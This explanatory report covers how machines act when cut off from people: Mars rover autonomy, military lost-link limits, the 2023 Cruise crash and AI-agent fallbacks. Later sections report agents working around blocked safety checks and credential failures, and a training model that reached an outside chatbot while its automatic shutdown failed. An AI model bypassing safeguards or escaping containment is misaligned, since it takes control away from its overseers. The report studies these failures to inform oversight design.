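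Since February 2026 the rover has been able to make this check itself. Its new software, Mars Global Localization, compares a panorama with an orbital map stored on board and finds the rover's position to within about 25 centimetres in about two minutes. Before relying on the software, engineers tested it on data from 264 earlier stops, and it found the right location every time.

The calculation runs on a commercial processor that the rover originally used to communicate with a small helicopter. The processor is much faster than the rover's main computers but, unlike them, isn't built to withstand radiation. Maimone and colleagues found at least 46 memory cells that couldn't reliably hold a value. They blocked off the faulty memory and had the program run more than once, accepting an answer only if two runs agreed, normally to within 10 centimetres. In its first full use, on 2 February,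 one attempt failed and the next two gave identical results.

Repeating the calculation guards against random memory errors but wouldn't catch a mistake in the map, which would affect every run in the same way.

The early runs took place after a drive had ended. By October, according to Maimone, the rover's newest software could check its position during a drive. JPL suggests that the rover could now drive potentially unlimited distances without contacting Earth, but it still needs a map. The map engineers sent in December 2025 covered about one square kilometre. On any longer route, people still have to find and mark beforehand the sand that AutoNav can't detect.

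### Routes planned by an AI model

In December 2025 the team had an AI model do part of the planners' work. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives, of 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, for which Anthropic's model Claude chose the waypoints. Claude did this on Earth before each drive, and AutoNav steered the rover on Mars as usual.

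JPL's engineers gave Claude background information from their years of driving the rover. The model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and built a route from ten-metre segments. It then critiqued and revised its draft and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Engineers ran the commands through JPL's rover simulation, checking more than 500,000 variables, and reviewed the route themselves before sending it.

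JPL's announcement describes a route created without input from human planners, using the same imagery they rely on. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers made minor changes, and that Claude hadn't seen the pictures taken from the ground. In one place, those pictures showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the rover planners divided the route there more finely. The drives therefore tested a route that AI drafted and people corrected.

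That correction was small, but it concerned sand, the hazard that the later checks are worst at catching. If the model had sent the rover towards a boulder, AutoNav would probably have found a way around it. But AutoNav can't recognise sand, and a simulation can only include the sand that people know about. The slip limit would still stop the rover, but only after its wheels had started slipping.

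The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve route-planning time. Two successful drives show that the method can work, but they are too few to show how often the model would make a serious mistake or how often reviewers would miss one.

### Why one plan a day is enough

At top speed, the rover moves about half a centimetre between fault checks, so it can stop almost as soon as its software detects a problem. It can then usually wait there for the next plan, which delays its work but seldom puts it in danger.

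The ground also changes very little while the team works. Planners can spend hours on a route using yesterday's pictures, which are still accurate, whereas a plan for a city street could be wrong within seconds. But the sand ripple that stopped the rover in 2022 shows that even on Mars, a path that was safe once may not be safe again.

Perseverance also gets an unusual amount of human attention. Its robotics team alone has had up to 60 engineers, although many also had other jobs. They only have to understand one machine, and they know which software it runs and what state it was in at its last transmission, so their simulator can predict its behaviour closely. They also have time to correct a plan before sending it. Few users of AI agents could review a plan this thoroughly.

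Even so, some errors get through. Midway through the 2022 campaign, the rover's software received an internal message at a moment when it had no instructions for handling it, so it restarted in a safe mode and waited. The team found the cause, switched off the function that had sent the message, and resumed driving after a four-sol break. An error can also leave a rover stuck permanently, as happened to Spirit when it drove into a sand trap in 2009.

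## Limits given to military systems before they lose contact

Before a mission, commanders decide where a military drone may go, what it may attack and for how long, and what it should do if it loses contact. They set these limits in advance because an enemy is trying to cut the link and contact may end without warning, whereas controllers on Earth know when they will next hear from a Mars rover.

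### Why military links are narrow

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a radio link uses. A formula that Claude Shannon published in 1948 gives the most information a noisy link can carry:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A link with a band one million hertz wide and a signal 15 times as strong as the noise can carry up to 4 million bits per second, enough for good video. If a jammer makes the noise 225 times as strong, the capacity falls to about 93,000 bits per second. The operator could still send an order to turn back, but would have only a poor picture on which to base that decision.

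Military units also limit their own links. A radio transmission can reveal the sender's position, so an aircraft that needs to hide may keep silent. It can still receive a recall order, but the commander won't know whether the order arrived. Vehicles that share a channel also have to divide its capacity. If twenty aircraft share 2 million bits per second, each gets an average of 100,000.

Lethal autonomous weapons find and attack targets without manual control. The Congressional Research Service says their expected advantage is that they can operate when communications are poor or blocked.

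### What a commander can fix in advance

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) is a draft from the government experts who discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) under a United Nations arms convention. It proposes the main limits, which restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself. A commander can also set conditions for aborting, such as a civilian vehicle appearing near the target.

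A machine can obey a limit only if it can measure what the limit restricts. To obey an area limit, it must know where it is, and an enemy who jams radio links may also jam or falsify satellite navigation. One remedy is to shrink the permitted area as the machine's position becomes less certain, as Perseverance does on Mars. A time limit needs only a clock, so it can still work when the machine has lost its link and cannot determine its position.

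A limit on target types depends on the software recognizing targets correctly. Decoys can fool it, and even a correct match with a type of truck doesn't show who is inside. Abort conditions have a similar weakness because they depend on what the system can sense. A camera may detect a bus, but it can't detect a ceasefire that two governments have just agreed to.

A cap on the number of attacks limits the total damage even if the software makes bad choices. But a team can't keep a common count once its members lose contact with each other. If five aircraft are allowed three attacks in total and each applies the cap separately, they could make fifteen. The commander can avoid this by allotting one attack to each of three aircraft beforehand, but then loses an attack whenever one of those three fails to arrive.

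### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out American policy on these limits. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete engagements within a time and an area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator, and within any other relevant limits. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within these limits must end it or get more input from the operator before continuing. If the link is down, the weapon can't get that input and must end the engagement.

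Under this rule, a weapon that loses contact may still finish an attack alone if it stays within its limits. The directive sets no maximum area or time. A commander who intends a weapon to search a whole province for a day could satisfy the rule with very loose limits, although the law of war and the directive's other requirements would still apply.

Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that the 2012 version limited only the duration of an engagement, and that the 2023 version added a limit on its area. He also notes that the 2012 version required testing to "ensure" these results, which is a stronger demand than the 2023 version's requirement of sufficient confidence.

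The 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive also omits an earlier clause that barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from picking new targets after losing their link. The effect may be small, because the directive still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing contact would therefore count as autonomous and would normally need approval from senior officials.

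The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on how precisely the operator describes the target. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank is too general to qualify. A weapon sent to destroy four tanks that an operator has seen is semi-autonomous, while one sent to destroy any tank of the same model in a valley is autonomous, even if the valley contains only those four.

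Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. The directive exempts some weapons that defend bases, vehicles and vessels against attack while an operator supervises. By definition, that operator must be able to step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. A gun crew aboard a ship may be able to step in without any radio, but the exemption also covers weapons away from the base they defend, where supervision may depend on a link that an enemy can cut.

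The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic urged the government to limit such waivers and make the reviews transparent. Congress has since required the department to notify it of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The policy is now under revision. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. In a letter to the defense secretary about the risks of a hurried rewrite, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks to American troops, allies and partners if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. The deadline passed in early September, and *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*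 (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, noted that the government had still not published a new version late that month.

### Trials and combat use

In a programme called CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested how a team of aircraft could keep working through such interruptions. Until then, drones that lost contact had usually reverted to their last programmed mission. CODE's software let the aircraft share what their sensors found, divide up the work and change their plan, using short messages that needed little bandwidth.

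In November 2018 DARPA reported on three weeks of trials at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. A human mission commander gave the aircraft their objectives. They then searched for targets and carried out simulated attacks, including on targets that appeared during the flight, while facing simulated air defences. When organisers cut off communications and satellite navigation for long periods, the aircraft kept to the commander's objectives and adapted their plans without live direction.

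The trials showed that software can pursue an objective and reassign work during a blackout. They gave much weaker evidence about whether it would attack the right targets, because organisers chose the targets and no real civilians could enter the area. DARPA's announcements gave no rate of mistaken attacks. The US Navy took over the software in 2019, and in 2020 General Atomics used it to fly one of its jet-powered Avenger drones for more than two hours, alongside five simulated ones.

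Larger uncrewed combat aircraft have since begun flying. The US Air Force's first two designs for aircraft that accompany crewed fighters, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. In December 2025, an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile after the crew of a nearby radar aircraft authorised the shot. Supervising from another aircraft shortens the link, which makes it harder to jam, but puts the supervisor closer to the fighting. The Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which should reach an initial capability by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

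In Ukraine, small attack drones often lose their video link near the end of a flight, when the ground blocks the signal or a jammer is close by. Many now carry software that tracks a target in the camera image once the operator has marked it on the screen, so the drone can complete the attack even if the link fails.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in March 2025 that autonomous guidance had raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The figures don't come from a controlled trial, but a gain close to that size would explain the demand for guidance kits. In July 2025 Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 of them.

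Under the American definitions, this kind of drone is semi-autonomous because a person picks the target. The drone fits that description only while the software tracks the same object. If smoke hides a truck and the software resumes tracking on a similar one, the drone is attacking something nobody selected. Both armies also use drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect. The operator can watch and steer until impact, but the fibre limits the drone's range and can snap.

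### What a machine does when the link drops

Designers usually treat a link as lost after a set time without a valid message. If that time is too short, the machine will abandon missions over brief interruptions. If it is too long, the machine will operate unsupervised for a long time before its lost-link instructions take effect. Those instructions generally combine four behaviours.

| Behaviour | When it fits | Main drawback |
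|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The route home is safe and there is enough fuel | Jamming alone is enough to end the mission |
| Loiter in a set area | The interruption will probably be short | The machine uses fuel and may be exposed to attack |
| Continue the mission | The commander approved the task in detail and the scene changes slowly | Nobody can correct a mistake or call the machine back |
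| Abort the attack | An approval has expired or a limit no longer holds | The target may escape, and a weapon already in flight still has to come down somewhere |

A drone that loses its link might loiter for ten minutes in case the link returns, then fly home while it still has enough fuel. Flying and attacking can also have separate rules, so that an aircraft may continue along its route to take photographs but may no longer fire.

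These instructions can fail too. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault stopped it from turning back as it should have, and it flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. A year earlier, an American fighter shot down a Reaper drone over northern Afghanistan after the drone's operators lost control and it headed for the border.

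### How an approval goes stale

A commander approves an attack based on what they know at the time. The approval becomes less reliable if the target moves, other people arrive, or the reason for the attack disappears.

A truck that can travel at 10 metres per second could be anywhere within 600 metres of its starting point after one minute, and within 6 kilometres after ten. The area a weapon might have to search is then a hundred times larger, and will usually contain more objects that the software could mistake for the truck.

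Even when a target can't move, civilians may reach it after the last look. Suppose civilian vehicles cross a bridge at random, one every two hours on average. The chance that at least one reaches the bridge within t hours of the last look is 1 − e^(−t/2), which is about 8% after ten minutes, 39% after an hour and 86% after four hours. Real traffic is less random, and a commander who knows when the morning bus crosses can choose a safer time. A single time limit can't suit every target, because an hour-old approval might still be sound for a warship far from other vessels but worthless for a truck in a town.

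Even over a working link, a person who needs a few seconds to respond may be too late to stop a strike. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. According to NATO's commander, Wesley Clark, the officer guiding the bomb by video saw a passenger train less than a second before impact. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, but the train had slid forward and that bomb hit it too. At least ten people died.

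International law relies on someone being able to react to such changes. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. When a weapon has lost contact, there may be no one who can see this. Either the weapon's own sensors have to detect the change, or the commander has to set limits tight enough to make such a change unlikely.

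### The dispute over control given in advance

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that a decision made beforehand doesn't give people control over the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued since 2021 that someone who activates such a weapon doesn't choose the specific target, or the exact time and place of the attack. Judging whether civilian harm would be excessive depends on those details. In The Express Tribune (2026), the organisation warned of serious legal, ethical and humanitarian problems if the use of these weapons isn't constrained.

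The United States replies that human judgement covers more than the last moment. The Congressional Research Service explains that, under US policy, such judgement means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control. At the United Nations talks in 2026, Türkiye's delegate similarly said that references to control should not imply constant direct control at every phase. Militaries have long relied on this kind of judgement for weapons such as artillery shells, which nobody can recall after firing.

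The comparison with a shell is limited because a gunner chooses where the shell will land, while a weapon that searches a valley for tanks chooses where to strike. The commander decides less when the weapon has more possible targets to choose from.

Supporters also argue that machines may do less harm. In a 2018 paper summarised by the Congressional Research Service, the American government argued that automated identification and targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. Human supervision doesn't guarantee sound judgement either, as when supervised Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. These are good reasons not to treat a last-second human approval as sufficient. But more accurate targeting doesn't help if the choice of target is out of date.

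Limits set in advance give the most convincing control when the commander can predict fairly well what the weapon will hit. A drone that finishes an attack on a marked vehicle a few seconds after losing its link comes close to meeting this condition, but a weapon that searches for a class of vehicle for hours among civilian traffic does not, even if both stay within their limits. The UN draft contains much the same test, which is whether those responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects.

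Governments haven't agreed on how strict that test should be. The experts' final report of September 2026 affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). But according to a Washington Post investigation cited by 谭, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed on the last day, including requirements that weapons behave predictably and reliably and that humans review targets identified by AI before a strike. By then 76 states supported negotiating a treaty. In November the convention's members failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

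### How the military case differs from the civilian ones

An enemy who learns a weapon's rules can choose when to jam it, whereas the bad weather or dead spots that may cut off a driverless car occur regardless of the car's rules. Jamming protects the target if the weapon needs an operator's consent to attack, but if the weapon attacks unless an operator vetoes it, jamming removes the operator's chance to prevent a mistake. An enemy may also send false orders, so the weapon has to check that an order is genuine before obeying it, even an order to stop.

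Stopping is also riskier for military systems. A rover can wait for the next plan and a car can often pull over, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and an enemy may capture a ground vehicle that halts. Commanders therefore have a reason to let a machine continue when a civilian operator would have it stop.

A weapon's mistakes are also harder to detect because it is supposed to cause harm. When a rover hits a rock or a car hits a cyclist, the failure is obvious. But a weapon may record the same events whether it destroys a truck full of refugees or a truck full of ammunition, since either could be the right type of vehicle, inside the area, before the deadline. If the link stays down and nobody reaches the site, the commander may never find out which truck was hit, and may send out the next weapon with the same limits.

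## What a machine does when nobody answers

A machine that requests help may get no reply because the link has failed or because the operator is asleep, and it often can't distinguish between the two. Its designers therefore have to choose a fallback state for it to enter when it gets no answer or can't continue.

A machine that gets no answer can stop where it is, continue within limits, retreat to somewhere safer, or hand the job to another system. A military drone that flies home after losing its link is retreating. When one of Waymo's remote assistance centres fails, Waymo hands the job over by automatically sending the cars' requests to another centre.

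Stopping means abandoning the task, while continuing and retreating carry much the same risks as they do for a military drone. Handing over to a second system works only if that system hasn't failed along with the first.

### Two weeks without commands on Mars

About every 26 months, Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, which is called solar conjunction. Hot gas around the Sun distorts radio signals, so a rover might receive a command with parts missing or altered. NASA considers a corrupted command more dangerous than no command, so its controllers send none for about two weeks.

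Before a planned communications gap, Mars rover engineers load instructions for the whole period. During the gap in October 2021, Perseverance stayed parked but kept measuring the weather and recording sounds. These activities are safe to repeat for days without supervision, whereas a drive could leave the rover in a position that nobody on Earth had checked.

A rover enters safe mode when it has a fault that nobody anticipated. It abandons its plan, keeps itself warm and powered, and listens for instructions at set times. Perseverance and Curiosity can do this for months because their power comes from the heat of decaying plutonium, not sunlight.

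A long silence may also mean that the machine's own radio has failed. Spacecraft commonly carry a timer that restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If the timer runs out, the spacecraft tries its backup radio equipment. Before conjunction, controllers have to set the timer for longer than the planned silence, or the spacecraft would try its backup equipment even though its radio works.

### Pulling over

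The car industry calls a driverless vehicle's fallback state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name overstates how safe this state is. The term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level. A car can meet this definition by stopping in its lane or by parking at the kerb.

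Aurora designs its trucks to reach safety on their own if remote staff don't respond. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that a car can keep driving after losing contact until it finds a suitable place to pull over. If the link is working but very slow, staff have instructions to escalate the problem. When a Motional car loses its connection while staff are helping it, it moves to a safe position or stays in one, and the company may send people to deal with it.

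Waymo and Aurora keep their detailed procedures confidential, so outsiders can't check how often their vehicles stop somewhere dangerous. Tesla's low-speed remote driving and Waymo's tool for moving a car slowly onto the shoulder are both meant for cars that have stopped in a bad place.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Pulling over can itself cause harm if the car's software has misjudged the situation. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over.

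Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause, and published their findings in January 2024. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports into a single timeline.

The Cruise car, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated towards an empty crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman then started to cross there against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles per hour and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

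She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Exponent found that the car would have missed her if it had braked immediately, but its software sent the command to brake about half a second later. The car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact |
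| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | The car began to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected and saw that the car was already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The software responded to the wheel slip by gradually stopping the car |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest |

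The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for as much as 100 feet.

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the car pulled over because its software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. Moving out of traffic would have been sensible after a minor side impact. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, and the car behaved as designed, but its engineers had not designed it for this situation.

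The car waited only a twentieth of a second between stopping and moving again. Remote staff connected about three seconds later, too late to prevent the movement. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their permission to move. That rule would have left it standing in a city lane until someone had looked at the pictures, which would have been a minor drawback after a collision with a pedestrian.

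The legal scholar Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. That is a reason to be cautious about how heavily the firm stressed that the crash would not have happened without the Nissan driver. Cruise was also paying Exponent, yet Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. That concession supports Koopman's criticism more strongly than the same opinion from an opponent of Cruise would.

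California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not told regulators about the dragging. In November Cruise recalled its software. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, recorded the defect as the cars trying to pull over after some collisions when they should have stayed still.

Waymo's letter says its cars, too, pull over when they detect a collision, even if no person has confirmed it. Pulling over clears the road after a minor bump, but it is safe only if the software can tell when someone is trapped under the car.

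### Waiting, rerouting or ending the process

A software agent has no momentum, so it can usually stop between steps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several fallbacks in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, and waits for the answer. Waiting leaves the decision with the user, but an agent that asks just after the user goes home may make no progress until morning.

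In auto mode, an automated reviewer makes most of these decisions. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program's code). The agent tried to delete branches from a shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A safer route would be to list the branches it proposed to delete.

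The agent may instead look for a way around the block. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent tried to release software, failed a safety check, and tried again with an option that skipped the check. In a third, an agent couldn't log in to a service and began searching the computer for other credentials. Anthropic therefore tells the agent not to work around a refusal, and makes it stop and ask the user after repeated denials. If no user is present, the process ends.

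Ending the process reliably stops the agent from taking another bad step. But it also leaves every file and server as it was at that moment, and may lose the agent's record of what it was doing. Saving that record after each step reduces the loss, because a person or another agent can then resume the work.

Trying a safer route makes most sense when the alternatives are easy to reverse. If all the remaining options are irreversible, the agent should wait, or end the process if nobody is going to answer.

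### When stopping is unsafe

A car that stops in a traffic lane may cause a rear-end collision or delay a fire engine. NHTSA opened an investigation of Cruise in December 2022 and found that immobilised vehicles can increase the risk of a crash. According to Koopman, Cruise's cars had caused tension with San Francisco officials before the 2023 crash by getting in the way of emergency crews.

Software can also stop at a bad point. Suppose an agent is moving 100 dollars between two accounts in a database. If it stops after subtracting the money from one account but before adding it to the other, the money disappears from the records.

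Databases prevent this by grouping the steps into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent's process ends halfway through, the database undoes the first step. But if the agent pauses there to ask a question, the transaction stays open, and the database may prevent anyone else from changing either account. Waiting does more harm here than ending the process, so the agent should ask before it starts the transaction.

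A transaction in one database can't undo a change in another company's system. If an agent cancels a flight and then stops before booking a replacement, the traveller has no flight. If it books the replacement first and then stops, the traveller has two flights to pay for, which is easier to put right.

The order of steps also matters when people depend on a service. If an agent shuts down a shop's payment system to update it, then waits overnight for permission to start the new version, the shop can't take payments until morning. Engineers often avoid this by starting the new version alongside the old one and switching customers to it once it works. The agent can then stop at almost any point without interrupting the service.

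### OpenAI's 35-second halt

Sometimes a person or a monitoring system has to stop an agent from outside. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement from 18 November 2026, describes safeguards for the company's most advanced models, including a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the statement, adds that training is offline and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

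OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks all research jobs that run a model, including those that train and test agents. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the system checks whether a job still has permission to run when the job requests more output from the model. After someone orders a halt, the system refuses the next request. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the system uses a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

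An agent that runs a command every two seconds can run 17 commands in 35 seconds, and a single command can delete thousands of files in less time. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, an agent could copy about 4.4 gigabytes in those 35 seconds, enough to hold many companies' customer records. The halt can limit a long series of harmful actions, but it can't reliably prevent a single fast action. To prevent that, OpenAI has to keep the agent away from valuable files and outside networks.

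The 35 seconds also start only after a person or an automated monitor has decided to intervene. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. In 30 minutes, the same agent could run 900 commands. Detecting problems sooner would usually prevent more harm than halting the agent faster.

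A halt order can also fail. In September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, a model in training found a way to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

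If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until Control Room is working again.

### Three conditions for a safe fallback

A machine must be able to reach its fallback state without help, even when a part it normally relies on has failed. In January 2004 the rover Spirit had a problem with its flash memory, which stores data when the power is off. Its software restarted, hit the same problem, and restarted again, dozens of times. The rover stayed awake at night and drained its batteries until engineers commanded it to start without using the flash memory. Cruise's fallback had a similar weakness, because the car needed a correct understanding of the crash to pull over safely, and its software had misunderstood the crash.

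The fallback must also stay harmless for as long as the machine may need it. In June 2018 a dust storm blocked the sunlight that powered the rover Opportunity, which shut down almost everything to save energy. That would have been enough for a short storm, but this one lasted for weeks, and the rover never contacted Earth again. A car at the kerb can usually wait several hours, while an open database transaction may delay other users within seconds.

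A fallback that is safe for one machine may be dangerous if many use it at once. Waymo had about 3,000 cars in six cities in February 2026, an average of 500 per city, so a mobile network failure in one city could leave hundreds of them looking for somewhere to stop. Stopped cars can block one another and other road users, as they did during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Solar conjunction cuts off every spacecraft at Mars at about the same time, but it causes little trouble because the spacecraft don't block one another.

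Software agents can also obstruct one another. If a shared service fails and a thousand agents each try again after exactly one minute, their requests arrive together and may overload the service just as it recovers. Engineers usually prevent this by making each agent wait a random time before retrying, and longer after each failure.

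## How a machine decides when to ask for help

A machine can get help from a human only if its software detects that it needs help. Asking too often wastes people's time and may lead them to stop reading the questions properly, but asking too rarely leads to mistakes that a person would have prevented.

### The asking rule

The simplest rule for choosing between acting and asking comes from research on machines that read printed characters. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow analysed a machine that could either name a character or reject it for special handling, such as inspection by a person. Chow assigned a penalty to each error, rejection and correct reading, and showed that the total penalty is lowest if the machine rejects every character for which its chance of error exceeds a fixed threshold. The threshold depends only on the three penalties.

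The same reasoning applies to a machine that can ask a human before it acts. Let p be the estimated chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking, including the human's time and any delay. Acting without asking costs p·L on average. Asking costs c, provided the human always catches the error. The machine should therefore ask when:

p·L > c

Suppose a wrong command would take 1,000 minutes to fix and a question takes one minute. Then L is 1,000 and c is 1, so the machine should ask whenever the chance of error is above 0.1%.

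Humans don't catch every error. If q is the chance that the human catches it, a wrong action still goes ahead with probability p(1 − q) after the machine has asked. Asking then costs c + p(1 − q)L, which is less than p·L when:

p·L·q > c

If the human reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, the threshold for asking rises from 0.1% to about 0.74%. A command with a 0.5% chance of being wrong would be worth sending to a perfect reviewer, but not to this one. The command is no safer to run just because asking is less useful. Designers who can't find a better reviewer can still reduce L, for example by having the agent save a copy of each file before changing it.

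The rule also ignores wrongful refusals, in which the human blocks a correct action. If the human wrongly refuses a share r of correct actions, and each refusal causes a loss of B, the machine should ask only when p·L·q > c + (1 − p)·r·B. Suppose the human wrongly refuses one correct action in twenty, and each refusal wastes 20 minutes. The threshold for asking then roughly doubles, to 0.2% if the human catches every error and 1.5% if the human catches 13.6% of them.

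A single threshold for all actions makes little sense, because the harm from a mistake and the delay from a question vary so much between them. If an agent opens the wrong file, it may lose a second, so a one-minute question is never worthwhile, however likely the mistake. If deleting a company's only copy of its records would destroy a million minutes of work, the agent should ask a perfect reviewer whenever the chance of error exceeds one in a million. No software can reliably estimate chances that small, so in practice the agent should always ask before deleting them. For a Mars rover, a question can use up the rest of a sol, and a serious mistake can end the mission.

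### Taking account of who will answer

Chow's rule depends only on how uncertain the machine is, and treats the human as equally useful on every question. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) instead trained software to take account of the person who would answer, an approach they called learning to defer. The software learns from past cases that include both the correct answer and the human's answer. Training penalizes it for each wrong final answer, whether its own or the human's, and for each deferral. It can therefore learn to decide a difficult case itself if the human tends to get that kind of case wrong.

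Madras and colleagues tested the method on criminal justice and health records with simulated decision-makers, some of whom were biased or did worse on certain groups. Even with these flaws, learning to defer often made the combined decisions of software and human more accurate or fairer.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how to train one model both to answer and to defer. The method adds "defer" to the model's list of possible answers and uses a training penalty that leads to the best rule if the model has enough data and capacity. If asking the human has no drawback in itself, that rule is to defer whenever the human is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. In one test, the model sorted photographs into ten categories alongside a simulated expert who knew some categories perfectly and guessed at the rest. Under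 this rule, the model should defer on photographs from the categories the expert knows, even when it is fairly confident, and answer the rest itself, even when it is unsure.

A machine should ask for help only if the gain in accuracy outweighs any delay or other loss that asking causes. Suppose a car is 90% sure how to get past some cones, remote staff are right 98% of the time in such scenes, and a mistake causes a loss of 1,000 units. Asking reduces the expected loss from mistakes by 0.08 × 1,000 = 80 units, so the car should ask if the loss from asking is less than 80. If staff are right only 85% of the time, the car should rely on its own judgement even if asking causes no delay or other loss. Staff do make mistakes. A Waymo assistant, for example, gave a car wrong information about a school bus.

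The method needs many cases in which someone recorded the human's answer and later established the right one. Collecting these is feasible for X-rays or loan applications, but much harder for a road layout that a car encounters once a year. What the machine learns from them also goes out of date when the staff change or get tired.

### Whether language models know when they are wrong

The asking rule is only as good as the machine's estimate of p. Researchers call a model calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.

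Language models can be well calibrated on short questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that the probabilities large models assigned to multiple-choice answers were close to how often those answers were right. The models could also propose an answer and then estimate the chance that it was correct. They were less reliable at predicting which questions they could answer when the type of question was new. Further training can damage calibration. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated on a set of exam questions before the training that made it a helpful assistant, and much less so afterwards.

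An agent's work is harder to judge because it consists of many steps, and an early mistake may not show until much later. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at programming tasks. All the models were overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling likely successes from likely failures. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked. Some models became less overconfident after seeing examples of their own failures, and then chose more wisely which tasks to attempt.

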